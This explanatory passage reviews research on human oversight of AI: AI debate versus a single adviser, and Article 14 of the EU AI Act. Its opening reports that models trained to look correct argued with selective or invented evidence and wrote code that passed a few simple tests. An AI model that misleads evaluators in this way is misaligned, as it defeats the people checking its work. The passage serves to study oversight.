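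Before training, the question-answering model often began by arguing for one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and used selective or invented evidence. Training had removed the kind of contradiction that helped participants in Si and colleagues' study catch errors. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried.

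When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded real correctness, the models misled people far less, so the problem seems to come from rewarding answers for looking right. The models were small and are now old, and people had only three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Companies now have better ways to check mathematics and code, but these don't cover most of what people ask chatbots.

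### Two advisers or one

Debate is one proposal for helping a person judge a more knowledgeable AI. Two AIs argue for rival answers over several rounds, and the person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. They hoped that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer and answers questions.

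In the example of the nurse's number, one AI might say it came from a hospital's website, and the other might point out that the page is for that hospital's own patients. The caller then has a specific claim to check, even without knowing any more about advice lines.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. But much of that gain could come from the debaters revealing what was in the story.

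In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on.

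In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judged claims such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters in one format and a single adviser in the other. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. The difference was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for skeptics.

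The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time because the researchers assigned its position at random. People were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. A real adviser would be right more often. If people reacted in the same way, their average accuracy would be higher than it was with debate as long as the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a related objection, that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not choose makes the single-adviser format look weaker than it is.

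People judging debates chose the right side 70% of the time, compared with 37% when a lone adviser was wrong. This suggests that debate helps people catch more errors only if it works equally well on questions the AI would get wrong by itself. On those questions, the AI arguing for the truth may not have the best arguments. The debate sessions also took about 11 minutes per claim, far longer than most people would spend checking a chatbot's answer.

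Carro and colleagues ran newer experiments with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims were about little-known developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. People's accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group had started well below 50%, though, so some of its gain may just be a return to chance level. Judging from the percentages, that group had about 90 people and the single-adviser group about 80, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the final nine-point gap. Combining the votes of several people who had read the same debate, with more weight for confident votes, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting groups discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

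Debate has also failed in a setting closer to ordinary fact-checking. Jain and colleagues showed some people two versions of the AI's research, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. They did no better than without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and may have ignored both versions. Search results and quotations without arguments helped significantly more.

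### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

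The article covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and AI built into products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that gives someone a nurse's phone number would not normally be covered.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

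Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and being aware of automation bias may not help them much, since it only partly protected Skitka's students. An override button doesn't help an overseer who doesn't notice the error. A company could test whether its overseers notice errors by planting known ones among the system's ordinary outputs, then counting how many they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.
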